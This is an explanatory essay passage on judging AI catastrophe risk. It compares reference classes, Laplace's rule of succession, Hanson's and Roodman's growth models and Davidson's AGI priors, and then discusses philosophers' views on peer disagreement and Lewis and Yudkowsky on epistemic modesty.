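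taw listed no cases, and the number of cases matters even if every one of them failed. A simple guide is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After 200 failures and no successes, the chance is 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent. After 20 failures it is 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. The trials also have to be separate. Ten sects that worked out the same date from the same verse amount to something closer to one failure than ten.

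In the comments, a reader called Roko argued that reference classes help predict outcomes because things with the same visible features often share the hidden features that determine what happens to them. Religious prophecies and warnings about AI visibly share the conclusion that the world as we know it will end. If the prophecies failed because the prophets had no information about the future, their failure is little evidence against a warning that comes from studying how AI systems work. But if they failed because people enjoy believing that their own generation is the decisive one, the warnings about AI may well have the same flaw. taw's reference class doesn't show which explanation is right, because it records only that the predictions failed.

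Yudkowsky summed up taw's position as "on average, nothing ever happens for the first time", and mentioned the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Another commenter defended taw by pointing out that this ignores all the times somebody promised an amazing first and nothing happened. A third asked whether anyone who would have believed in flying machines before 1903 must also believe in perpetual motion. They need not, because birds fly and physics rules out perpetual motion, but this answer relies on facts about how each machine would work. Both machines belonged to the class "machines that nobody has built" in 1900, so nobody could have used that class to tell which one to expect.

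### What a list of failed dooms leaves out

A commenter on taw's post began a list of failed predictions of disaster. Britons in the 1890s worried about running out of coal, people in the 1960s expected food shortages, and others later feared global cooling and running out of oil. In each case the economy went on growing at 2 or 3 per cent a year. Yudkowsky replied that the examples might be cherry-picked, and listed nuclear weapons, powered flight, the Moon landing and the internet as developments that an appeal to the past would have missed. The commenter answered that none of these had changed the long-run growth rate. That is a fair point about growth, but growth statistics do not show that nuclear weapons gave governments the means to kill hundreds of millions of people within hours.

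A compiler would also have to decide how to score warnings that people heeded. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out. The worst did not happen, but the warning was sound. Suppose that only 10 of 100 warnings were sound, and that people acted on nine of those in time, so only one disaster occurred. A historian who counts disasters would report a success rate of 1 per cent. But 10 per cent of the warnings described a real danger, and a person deciding whether to act on the next warning needs that figure.

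The defence that a warning led people to prevent the harm can excuse almost any failed prediction, so anyone scoring predictions should ask for evidence that the danger existed. For ozone depletion, that evidence exists because scientists measured the loss. The millennium bug, a fault in how older software stored dates, is harder to score because programmers spent years fixing systems before 2000, and nobody knows how much would have failed otherwise.

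The list can't contain a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to add it. If a thousand planets like Earth each developed a technology with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, people would survive to write history on about 500 of them, and none of their histories would include an extinction. If the chance were 1 per cent, there would be about 990 histories, also without extinctions. (Some philosophers argue that survival is still some evidence of safety, since safer worlds contain more survivors.) The absence of survivors explains only why extinctions are missing from the record. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of witnesses, so if new technologies often came close to ending the world, history should contain more disasters on that scale.

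A weaker version of the colleague's point holds. Enough confident predictions of doom have failed that the engineer should start with a low probability for any new one. She can then ask whether this prediction differs from the failures in ways that matter. A starting probability of 1/202 means odds of 1 to 201. If she thinks the prediction's features, such as the number of AI researchers who take it seriously, are twenty times as common among sound warnings as among baseless ones, the odds become 20 to 201, or a probability of about 9 per cent. But she can't measure that factor of twenty within taw's class, which by taw's count contains no sound warnings. She would have to estimate it from warnings about smaller disasters and hope that the same signs apply.

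### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky's quickest reply to taw was a parody that put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and gave that class a success rate of zero. He then wrote "PONG" and invited taw to make the next move in "Reference Class Tennis". He developed the point in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, which contrasts three choices of reference class.

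| Reference class | Other members | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world (taw) | Apocalyptic prophecies | Nothing much will happen |
| Jumps in the rate of growth (Hanson) | Farming, industry | The whole economy will speed up enormously |
| Changes in how design happens (Yudkowsky) | The origin of life, the start of human invention | Forecasts that assume business as usual will prove far too cautious |

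Nothing in the reference classes themselves shows beforehand which one to use, although whatever happens, one of the three players will be able to say afterwards that the right class was obvious. Yudkowsky said he would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions than play.

Even people who agree on which past cases are relevant may reach opposite predictions if one uses the average of those cases and another uses the trend. In the comments, Hanson said that the record of earlier meetings between peoples was the obvious guide to meeting aliens. A critic said that those meetings had grown more peaceful as technology advanced, and asked why one shouldn't extrapolate that trend and conclude that aliens would be very peaceful.

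Hanson protested that he had never tried to end the discussion. Yudkowsky agreed that he usually didn't, but said Hanson had done so in one post, by treating further argument as suspect and as a way of showing off. In that post, *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson told readers to "expect to hear excuses" for why the next great change would be an exception, although he also asked for "a wary open mind". Another commenter pointed out that predicting that someone's evidence will be weak is different from refusing to hear it. That seems right, but a reader who has learned to call every claimed exception an excuse will find it hard to recognise a real one.

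Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. A man of fifty who smokes and runs marathons belongs to several groups, and the share of people who live to eighty is different among fifty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects not only accounts that define probability as a frequency but, in other versions, the other main accounts as well. These include accounts that treat probability as a degree of belief, if they specify which degree of belief a person ought to have.

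The usual advice is to choose the narrowest reference class that still has enough cases for reliable statistics. A doctor assessing a smoker who runs, for example, can look for data on other smokers who run. The narrowest class for advanced AI, machines that think better than their makers, has no members yet. Widening the class adds cases, but they resemble AI less and less.

LessWrong users were still repeating this exchange in 2025 and 2026. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a post from August 2025, links back to Yudkowsky's essay. After Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September, one writer tried to weigh the book against its critics and described the outside view as the idea that AI is another powerful technology like the internet, nuclear energy or biotechnology. A commenter objected that this was a single analogy labeled "the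 outside view". The writer replied that the conclusion was probably the weakest part of the post, because the two sides were so hard to reconcile.

### Three jumps in the rate of growth

Hanson's class has an advantage over taw's and Yudkowsky's because it comes with measurements. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes history as a series of growth modes. In each mode, the economy doubles at a steady interval until a much faster mode takes over. For the time before economies existed, Hanson used the size of the largest animal brains instead.

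| What was growing | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 148 | 5 weeks |
| Farmers | 860 years | 267 | 3 weeks |
| Industry | 15 years | 57 | 3 months |

The last column is the present doubling time of 15 years divided by each past speed-up. If the next mode resembles the earlier ones, the world economy will double every three weeks to three months. At three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year.

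Yudkowsky's essay lists these doubling times but says that Hanson extrapolated to a doubling time of one to two weeks. The figures differ because Hanson's paper contains two models. The doubling times in the table come from a model that adds several steady growth curves together. The table omits that model's extra mode between farming and industry, which has a doubling time of 58 years. With that mode included, the most recent speed-ups are factors of only about 15 and 4, and Hanson's forecasts for the next doubling time are 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years.

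Hanson preferred another model, in which one mode can blend gradually into the next. In this model, the industrial mode has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, and the world economy was growing more slowly only because the change from farming was still under way. Dividing 6.3 years by the model's speed-ups, all between about 140 and 250, gives his forecasts of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Yudkowsky seems to have taken the history from one model and the forecast from the other.

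Hanson's popular account has a similar mismatch. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he wrote that an economy doubling every 15 years would speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold, and would then double every week to a month. But 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. Starting from 6.3 years fits his range much better, giving roughly nine days to five and a half weeks. In an earlier message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he had put the next doubling time between one month and four years. Across these versions, Hanson's forecasts from a single reference class range from one week to four years, a factor of about 200.

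Hanson's choice of model also looks less secure when checked against the past. He refitted both models using only data up to 1900 and used them to predict the world economy's growth by 2000. The simple model predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it had the industrial mode taking over too late. Since then, the preferred model has erred in the opposite direction. It had the industrial mode becoming dominant in about 2020, but world output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, with no sign of a move towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

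The class is also very small, with only three speed-ups. One of them compares animal brains with human populations, and Hanson's figures for human numbers before 10,000 BC rest on two estimates. He also needed to know when the next jump would come, and the record is even less informative about its timing than about its size. The simple model puts the next transition in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which past mode the present one resembles.

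Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, asked why the past jumps had happened and whether the same causes were still at work. He noted that house prices rose for a long time and then fell without any great change in how housing markets work. He distinguished three kinds of problem. Engineers can calculate the path of the first Moon rocket because they understand every part of it. Someone planning a familiar kind of project should rely on how similar projects turned out. For something truly new, he thought it was best to reason about causes and draw only loose conclusions where the arguments strongly favored one side. For example, if the engineers who improve computers were minds running a million times faster than human ones, he expected progress to speed up but would not say by how much.

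When asked how surprised he would be if the series of jumps stopped, Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half. So Hanson, the main proponent of this outside view, did not think it settled the question.

The growth record is better evidence of how fast the world might change than of whether people would stay in control. Hanson did draw a lesson about control from it, arguing that those who started each new mode of growth gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than their predecessors had, because ideas spread more easily and economies depended more on one another. He therefore put the chance of a single AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and judged that Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent. A commenter replied that nobody could keep farming or steam engines secret for long, whereas a company can keep an AI's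 code on its own computers. Hanson's trend does not address this objection, because it rests on the details of AI.

Yet in the same exchange Hanson listed what the two men agreed on. They both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that it was "well worth considering now". So the best-known advocate of the outside view in this debate agreed with his opponent on the engineer's question of whether AI safety deserves serious attention.

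### A longer trend, and a date that has passed

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses the record of world output since 10,000 BC as his outside view. Growth has sped up over that period. He treats the forecast of continued slow growth as the inside view, because it relies on particulars such as falling population growth and the end of catch-up growth in poorer countries. Many people instead assume that steady growth is the natural baseline and that anything faster needs special proof, an assumption that fits the United States, where output per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820.

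The basic equation makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × (size)ᴮ

If B is zero, growth is steady. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55. At that value, each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46 per cent, and the next doubling takes only about 68 per cent as long. After a doubling that takes 19 years, the next ones would take about 13, 9 and 6 years. These and all later doublings would together take about 41 years, at which point output would become infinite. Roodman's full model, which adds random shocks and is fitted to the entire history, gives a median date of 2047 for the explosion and a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that it never happens.

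Output can't become infinite, and no forecast about the world economy deserves a confidence of 10⁻⁶⁹. That number assumes the model is correct, which is the main thing in doubt. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the same kind of equation to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The curve had fitted the historical estimates, but population growth slowed in the decades after they published.

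Roodman does not take his projection literally either. He thinks output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy may collapse because growth destroys something it depends on. Either way, the last two centuries make the world look more stable than it is. Holden Karnofsky draws a similarly limited conclusion in *A note on historical economic growth*. He writes that history gives no reason to demand an especially high standard of proof from people who say AI could transform the economy this century, whether it shows continuous acceleration or a few separate jumps. This conclusion depends much less on the data than a date of 2047 does, and it holds up even though estimates of ancient output are very rough.

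Some outside views that favour concern are based on extinctions rather than growth. Every other human species disappeared after our own spread across the world, and many large animals did too, so a person who places AI in the class of more capable newcomers has cause to worry. But people design AI and can test it first, an advantage Neanderthals did not have with *Homo sapiens*. The two sides disagree about how well people can use that advantage.

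### Seventy years without success

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson asked people who expect powerful AI soon to produce concrete outside-view models that support their forecasts. Tom Davidson built one kind of outside-view model in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He used it to work out what someone should expect about AGI if they know little more than how long people have been trying to build it.

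Laplace's rule gives a simple estimate. AI research was founded as a field at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956, so by 2026 it has gone 70 years without success. Under the rule, the chance of failing again in the next year is 71/72, and the chance of failing in both of the next two years is 71/72 × 72/73 = 71/73. Over ten years, the chance of continued failure is 71/81, so the chance of at least one success is 10/81, or about 12 per cent. In general, after m failures the chance of at least one success in the next n trials is n ÷ (m + n + 1).

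The result depends heavily on what one counts.

| Start of the count | Unit of trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of AGI in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | One year | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| 1843, Ada Lovelace's notes on a computing machine | One year | 183 | 10 | 5% |
| 2012, the start of the boom in neural networks | One year | 14 | 10 | 40% |
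| 1956 | One decade | 7 | 1 | 11% |

Changing the unit from years to decades makes little difference, but using a unit other than time can change the answer greatly. Suppose each trial is a year of one researcher's work, and the next ten years will contain as many of these trials as the previous seventy. The chance of success in those ten years is then just under 50 per cent. This unit is arguably better, because inventions depend on research and not just on the passage of time.

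The rule also gives the first attempt a 50 per cent chance of success, which is absurd for the first year of an ambitious research programme. Davidson's approach lets the analyst set a lower chance. If the first year's chance is set at 1 in 100, the estimate for the next ten years falls from 12 per cent to about 6 per cent. At 1 in 300, it falls to about 3 per cent.

A model like this is useful mainly for ruling out extremes, since an honest user would struggle to get either one in a million or near-certainty from it. A report on growth from Open Philanthropy applies similar reasoning to the economy, arguing that someone who distrusts every detailed model of growth should still give some probability to another great acceleration. However, the AGI model treats a year of spectacular progress the same as a year of none if neither produced AGI. Someone who has followed the field knows much more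 than that, and has good reason to move away from the 12 per cent. The figure is also only the probability that AGI arrives, not the probability of catastrophe.

### Using several classes at once

Since no single class is clearly right, the engineer might use several, as Luke Muehlhauser recommended in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). A forecaster makes a prediction from each plausible class, weights the predictions by how relevant each class seems, and then adjusts the result for what is known about the case itself. Someone choosing a restaurant does the same with online reviews, a friend's opinion and past experience of the cuisine. If they have just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet, that fact should override the combined forecast. Muehlhauser also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that somebody chose the class.

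Suppose the engineer uses three classes to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe this century. She estimates 1 per cent from failed prophecies, 5 per cent from dangerous technologies and 20 per cent from more capable newcomers. If she weights them at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the average is 0.5 + 1.5 + 4, or 6 per cent. The newcomer class contributes most of that despite having the smallest weight, so if she drops it as too far-fetched, the weighted average of the other two classes is only 2.5 per cent. The combined estimate still depends on her judgement, but a colleague can see the weights she chose and dispute a particular one.

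Adding reference classes doesn't help if all of them are poor. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Multitudinous outside views*, one forecaster complained about people who use a reference class that works badly just because they can't find a better one.

Muehlhauser's own example of a successful inside view shows how far an adjustment should go. For decades, the speed at which computer chips performed successive operations kept rising. An outside view would have projected the trend forwards, while people who understood the physics could see that heat and power consumption would become a problem in about 2005. The trend broke in 2004. A commenter suspected that the example relied on hindsight. A researcher who was already studying the chip industry's published roadmaps for Muehlhauser, as part of another project, reported the findings in the comments. The roadmaps contained warnings, well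 in advance, of obstacles with "no known manufacturable solutions", and the timing was about right. But the researcher found nobody who had said that the trend would actually stop, and the roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 still contained speed targets that turned out to be much too high. People in the industry could use their knowledge of the mechanism to predict when the trend would be in danger, which was valuable, but not whether engineers would find a way round the obstacles.

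### When should a base rate settle the question?

A student predicting when they will finish an essay should usually go by the base rate for past essays. Those essays are numerous and similar, anyone would choose them as the comparison before knowing the answer, and the late ones were recorded as faithfully as the early ones. Slightly different classes, such as essays in one subject or essays this year, give about the same figure. If the student insists that this time is different, Yudkowsky suggests offering them a bet.

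When those conditions fail, a base rate is only a starting point, and for AI catastrophe nearly all of them fail. The cases are few or poorly matched, the people who chose the classes mostly knew what answer they wanted, and the record could not include an extinction even if the danger were great. Most importantly, the answer ranges from under 1 per cent to 20 per cent or more, depending on which reasonable-sounding class one uses. Counting more carefully within one class therefore helps very little, and the engineer learns more by asking which features of the past cases caused their outcomes.

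She can also split the question in two and apply each record to the part it fits. The first part is whether AI will transform the world this century. Growth history and the rule of succession are relevant here, and neither makes the idea outlandish. The second part is whether such a transformation would end in catastrophe. Suppose she puts the chance of a transformation at 50 per cent and concludes from the long list of failed prophecies that the overall chance of catastrophe is only 1 per cent. She must then believe that if AI does transform the world, there is a 98 per cent chance that people will avoid catastrophe. Failed prophecies are poor evidence for that, because in almost all of them the predicted change never came.

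## How far should other people's disbelief change your mind?

Base rates leave the engineer with a wide range of answers, so she may decide to rely on other people's judgement instead. From her own reading of the argument, she put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, while ten colleagues she respects said 2 per cent. Depending on how much weight she gives them, she could end up between about 4 and 11 per cent. Philosophers have argued for two decades about how much weight is right. In 2017 a similar dispute began in the online communities that worry most about AI.

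### When an equal disagrees

Philosophers usually start with an epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as good at judging a question as you are. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines working out his share of a restaurant bill in his head. He gets $43 and a friend gets $45. In the many times they have done this before, each was right equally often when their answers differed. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks he should treat $43 and $45 as about equally likely.

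His reason is that he can't use the disputed sum to decide who got it wrong. "It's $43, so she made the mistake" assumes that his own answer is right. He has to judge who is more likely to have slipped on independent grounds, such as their past records, and those favour neither of them. If the friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, he could keep his own answer, because a quick check against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic and she evidently didn't make one.

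Confidence alone doesn't justify keeping a belief unchanged when someone else disagrees. Someone who adds up the numbers on a friend's lottery ticket and finds no match may be 99.9999 per cent sure that it lost. If the friend then adds them up and finds that it won, the first person should lose most of that confidence.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that giving one's own opinion extra weight leads to absurdity. Two friends who regard each other as peers judge a long series of horse races without learning the results. If one of them could reasonably be 70 per cent confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements that friend would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and would conclude that the other was the worse judge. But the friend has learned only that they often disagree, which is no evidence about who is better.

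Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people were judging. Suppose the evidence makes some hypothesis 20 per cent likely. One person reads it correctly and says 20 per cent, while a peer misreads it and says 80. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50 per cent, and the same would be true if the evidence had strongly favoured the hypothesis. Kelly also describes two peers who say 70 and 90 per cent when their evidence supports a credence of only 30, and who settle on 80 after they meet. The equal weight view makes this 80 reasonable, although neither of them had any good reason for a high figure.

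Kelly instead recommends weighing the original evidence together with the fact that others read it differently. This still requires people to move toward the opposing view, even when they are right. In one of his cases, a mathematician proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to several colleagues, making sure they don't influence each other. The proof is sound, but every colleague rejects it. Kelly thinks the mathematician should become less confident.

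The two sides are closer on the engineer's problem than they first appear. Kelly thinks people may stand firm to the extent that they have judged the evidence correctly, but the engineer can't tell whether she has, because an unsound argument feels sound to her if she has missed its flaw. Still, Kelly gives her a reason to keep examining the argument rather than just count how many people agree with it. If a colleague's objection rests on a factual mistake she can check, she has grounds for discounting it.

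Elga's rule also demands less than it seems to, because people have fewer peers in real disputes than when splitting a restaurant bill. In his example, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion. They have also discussed souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those too. Ann therefore thinks Beth is less likely than she is to be right about abortion, and doesn't count her as a peer on that question, however clever Beth is. But Elga accepts that if 99 genuine peers have judged a question independently, their view should swamp one's own.

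Opinions about AI likewise depend on views about whether machines can reason, how fast technology changes and how well markets detect danger. The engineer could use Elga's point to disqualify nearly everyone who disagrees with her, and a sceptic could do the same.

### The case for strong modesty

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, argued against this way out in 2017. He defended strict epistemic modesty, which gives your own conviction no more weight than any other peer's. He was writing for rationalists, the community around LessWrong, and for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He thought both groups were far too sure of themselves.

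His argument starts from symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After a full discussion, Adam is 80 per cent sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40 per cent sure. Oliver knows nothing about the tree but knows that they are peers. He should say 60 per cent, because favouring either of them would make his errors larger over thousands of such disputes. Lewis argues that Adam should say 60 per cent too, since being Adam doesn't make him more likely to be right. If Adam then moves back towards 80 because the shape of the leaves convinces him, he counts the leaves twice, as they were his reason for saying 80 in the first place. (Kelly would reply that Adam, unlike Oliver, can still look at the leaves.)

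When many people guess the number of sweets in a jar, the average is usually closer to the true number than nearly all the individual guesses, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the n guesses are independent, the typical error of their average is that of a single guess divided by √n. With ten people the error falls to about a third, and with a hundred to a tenth.

Experts' opinions deserve more than equal weight. Lewis compares an amateur's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Anyone who can read the clock learns nothing more from the sundial, so averaging the two would be a mistake. His example is a student who learns in an introductory economics course that minimum wages must destroy jobs. Economists know that argument and still disagree about minimum wages, so they presumably know something the student doesn't.

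People who want to overrule experts usually point to the experts' failings, such as bias or a poor forecasting record. Lewis's test is to ask them, "How are you better?" If economists forecast badly, an amateur has to show a better record. If ideology distorts economics, it probably distorts amateur economics too. Even an amateur who is less biased may know so much less that the economists are still more reliable. And if one group of experts is hopeless, another group may be better than both them and the amateur.

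Lewis suggests that people who think they have an argument the experts haven't heard show it to the experts. If the experts change their minds, the argument was as strong as it seemed. If their views barely change, the person who made the argument should become less confident in it, rather than decide that the experts are too stupid to understand it.

One critic tried applying Elga's argument to AI. He found AI researchers' objections to the danger very weak, and proposed that he should therefore stop counting them as his peers. Lewis replied that a crank who believes he has refuted a theorem could stop counting every mathematician as a peer for the same reason. Whether people agree with you is a poor test of their competence, because anyone who uses it will end up listening only to people who already agree with them.

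### How many separate opinions are there?

Lewis acknowledges that his averaging step works only to the extent that people's errors are independent. The engineer's colleagues read the same newspapers, trained in the same profession and take cues from one another. If one of them is wrong about AI, the others are probably wrong in the same direction, and averaging their views doesn't remove a shared error.

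Statisticians measure this with an effective number of opinions. If n people are equally reliable, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, the group is worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. For 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.2, this gives 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.2) = 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about five.

| Number of dissenters | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
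|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, a crowd of any size is worth at most five people with independent errors, so the hundredth dissenter adds almost nothing. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and 1,000 other people all put it at 2 per cent. Averaging all 1,001 estimates brings her down to about 2 per cent. If she counts the crowd as five people, the average is (20 + 5 × 2) ÷ 6, or 5 per cent. This assumes that her errors are unrelated to theirs, and nobody has measured the correlation for opinions about AI.

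The same discount applies to people who share her worry, including the signatories of the open letters.

Averaging can also produce too moderate a figure when people's evidence is separate. Suppose two people each start out giving a danger a 1 per cent chance of being real, and each then finds different evidence that raises the figure to 20 per cent. Their average is 20 per cent. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about 25, from 1:99 to 1:4, so the two together multiply them by about 610, to roughly 6:1, or 86 per cent. If both people had read the same book, 20 per cent would be right. The engineer therefore needs to know how people reached their figures as well as the figures themselves.

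### Where experts fail predictably

Yudkowsky made the opposite case the same year in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He agreed with Lewis about some experts. An amateur shouldn't expect to spot an error in the price of a widely traded share, because anyone who did could make money by trading until the price moved. But many institutions have no such mechanism, and Yudkowsky argued that people can often tell in advance which ones will go wrong.

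Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan. Some economists thought the bank was holding back the country's growth by creating too little money, and he believed them. If he had followed modesty, he would have assumed that the bank's professionals must have had reasons he hadn't thought of, such as Japan's ageing population or its huge public debt. But the officials who set the policy would not have grown rich by correcting a mistake, and an outsider who spotted one couldn't profit by fixing it. Since nobody was rewarded for being right, he saw no reason to assume that the policy was right. The bank later loosened its policy, and he took the economy's improvement as confirmation.

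A reviewer of *Inadequate Equilibria* places the book between mainstream sources, which respect high-status institutions too much, and most outsiders, who are cynical about them. The reviewer adds that people who claim to detect institutional failures need decent evidence that they are better than average. Yudkowsky himself warned sloppy readers, in the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, that "you will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it", whether or not it is there. One reader, commenting on the chapter *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, took the book's message to be that general rules about how far to trust experts do more harm than good, and that one should look at the incentives case by case. The reader agreed but found this fairly obvious.

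Yudkowsky also argued that nobody applies modesty consistently. He once asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do. The man replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky said that if the man could trust his own judgement over most of humanity's on that question, other people could do the same on other questions.

He thought the underlying mistake was to ignore most of what you know about yourself. Modest people, as he described them, reason that cranks also think their methods are good, so believing this about your own methods is no evidence of anything. But dreamers usually think they are awake. If people were dreaming a third of the time they thought they were awake, the same reasoning would require everyone reading this sentence to allow a one-third chance that they are asleep. A waking person has further evidence and should use it, even though a dreamer might claim to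 have it too.

Lewis had answers to most of this. He gave God's existence a credence of about 10 per cent, rather than ruling it out, because many intelligent and well-informed people believe. He didn't go higher because most believers didn't reach their belief independently, and because religious people are more likely to become philosophers of religion. He also replied that bad incentives rarely make experts worse than guesswork. For example, a drug company wants favourable trial results whether or not its drug works, but it gets them more easily if the drug works.

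Lewis was also unimpressed by Yudkowsky's examples. In the Japanese case, Yudkowsky took his argument from a recognised economist, so he was choosing between experts more than overruling them. The other main example was a single medical treatment. Lewis thought that even people known for being right against the consensus are like venture capitalists, whose bets beat chance but still mostly fail. When such a person attacks a consensus, Lewis would trust the consensus somewhat less but not switch sides.

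Lewis and supporters of Yudkowsky both cited the rationalists' track record, but drew opposite conclusions from it. Lewis said that when specialists looked at rationalist writing on free will, animal consciousness, quantum mechanics or decision theory, they usually had a low opinion of it, even when they shared its conclusions. A defender replied that philosophers can take decades to absorb new ideas. Lewis found it more plausible that one community was overconfident than that so many fields were failing at once. But in the comments under his essay he made an exception for AI, crediting the rationalists with "one big win (re. AI), yet little else".

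This exception covers the subject the engineer is asking about, so it helps the rationalists' case more than a success elsewhere would. But it is only one success, and in 2017 it consisted mainly of having taken AI risk seriously before other people did, which doesn't show that catastrophe is likely.

On the general dispute, Lewis seems right that pointing to an institution's bad incentives isn't enough to justify overruling it, and Yudkowsky seems right that those incentives affect how much weight it deserves. AI risk has some of the features Yudkowsky looks for. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and an investor who correctly foresees a catastrophe decades away has no obvious way to profit. So the fact that market prices show no sign of an AI catastrophe is much weaker evidence against one than the same fact would be about an oil shortage next year. People who raise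 the alarm also have incentives, because warnings bring them grants and readers.

### Does modesty defeat itself?

The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Many able philosophers reject it. If someone certain of the view meets an equally able philosopher who is certain it is false, the view requires them to drop to 50 per cent confidence in it. They then have no settled way to handle any other disagreement.

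Conciliationism covers views on which people should move towards a peer's opinion when the two disagree. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that such views can give incoherent advice when the dispute is about disagreement itself. He makes an exception for how to respond to disagreement, while holding that people should give ground on many other matters. Lewis adopted much the same exception and admitted that it was inelegant. In *Disagreement*, an interview with the magazine 3:16 AM, Christensen confessed to being "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be".

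The objection shows that a rule of modesty must have exceptions, but it doesn't justify the engineer in ignoring other people. Lewis describes someone who thinks the bins go out on Thursday, but sees on Tuesday that all the neighbours have put theirs out. That person should check the calendar, however philosophers settle the puzzle.

### Would people dismiss a real danger?

If the engineer averages her opinion with other people's, she treats them all as estimates of the same quantity. She can instead treat the world's dismissal the way she treated a single colleague's rejection of the argument, as an event that is more likely if the danger isn't real than if it is.

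Suppose someone starts with a credence of 20 per cent that the risk is serious. She thinks the world would dismiss a false alarm with probability 0.95 and a real risk of this unfamiliar kind with probability 0.5. The probability that the risk is real and dismissed is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the probability that it is a false alarm and dismissed is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If she learns that the world does dismiss it, her credence should fall to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.76), or about 12 per cent. This result depends heavily on how likely she thinks the world is to dismiss a real risk.

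| Probability that the world would dismiss a real risk | Her credence after it dismisses this one |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 3% |

Other people's disbelief is no evidence against a danger if they overlook real dangers as often as they ignore false ones, but it is nearly conclusive if they almost always notice real ones. Much of the disagreement between Lewis and Yudkowsky is about where AI belongs in this table.

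Her credence also depends on how often the world dismisses false alarms. If it dismisses 95 per cent of false alarms and half of real ones, learning that the world took the risk seriously would raise her credence to 71 per cent. That is suspiciously high, because people take plenty of false alarms seriously. In 1976, for example, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. If the world dismisses only 70 per cent of false alarms, dismissal lowers her credence to 15 per cent and acceptance raises it to 29 per cent. Actual opinion is somewhere between dismissal and acceptance, since most Americans want AI kept under human control but few rank the issue first. The earlier figures of 12 and 3 per cent therefore both assume that people are more dismissive than those she sees around her.

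People have dismissed dangers that turned out to be real. In 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol, after workers making the additive had died. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, was among those who warned that lead from car exhausts would harm the public. Companies kept selling the fuel, and the United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", twelve years before atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

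On other occasions the people who dismissed a warning were right. In 1910 newspapers spread fears that poisonous gas in the tail of Halley's comet would kill people as the Earth passed through it. Astronomers replied that the gas was far too thin, and nobody was harmed. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, critics feared that it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the planet.

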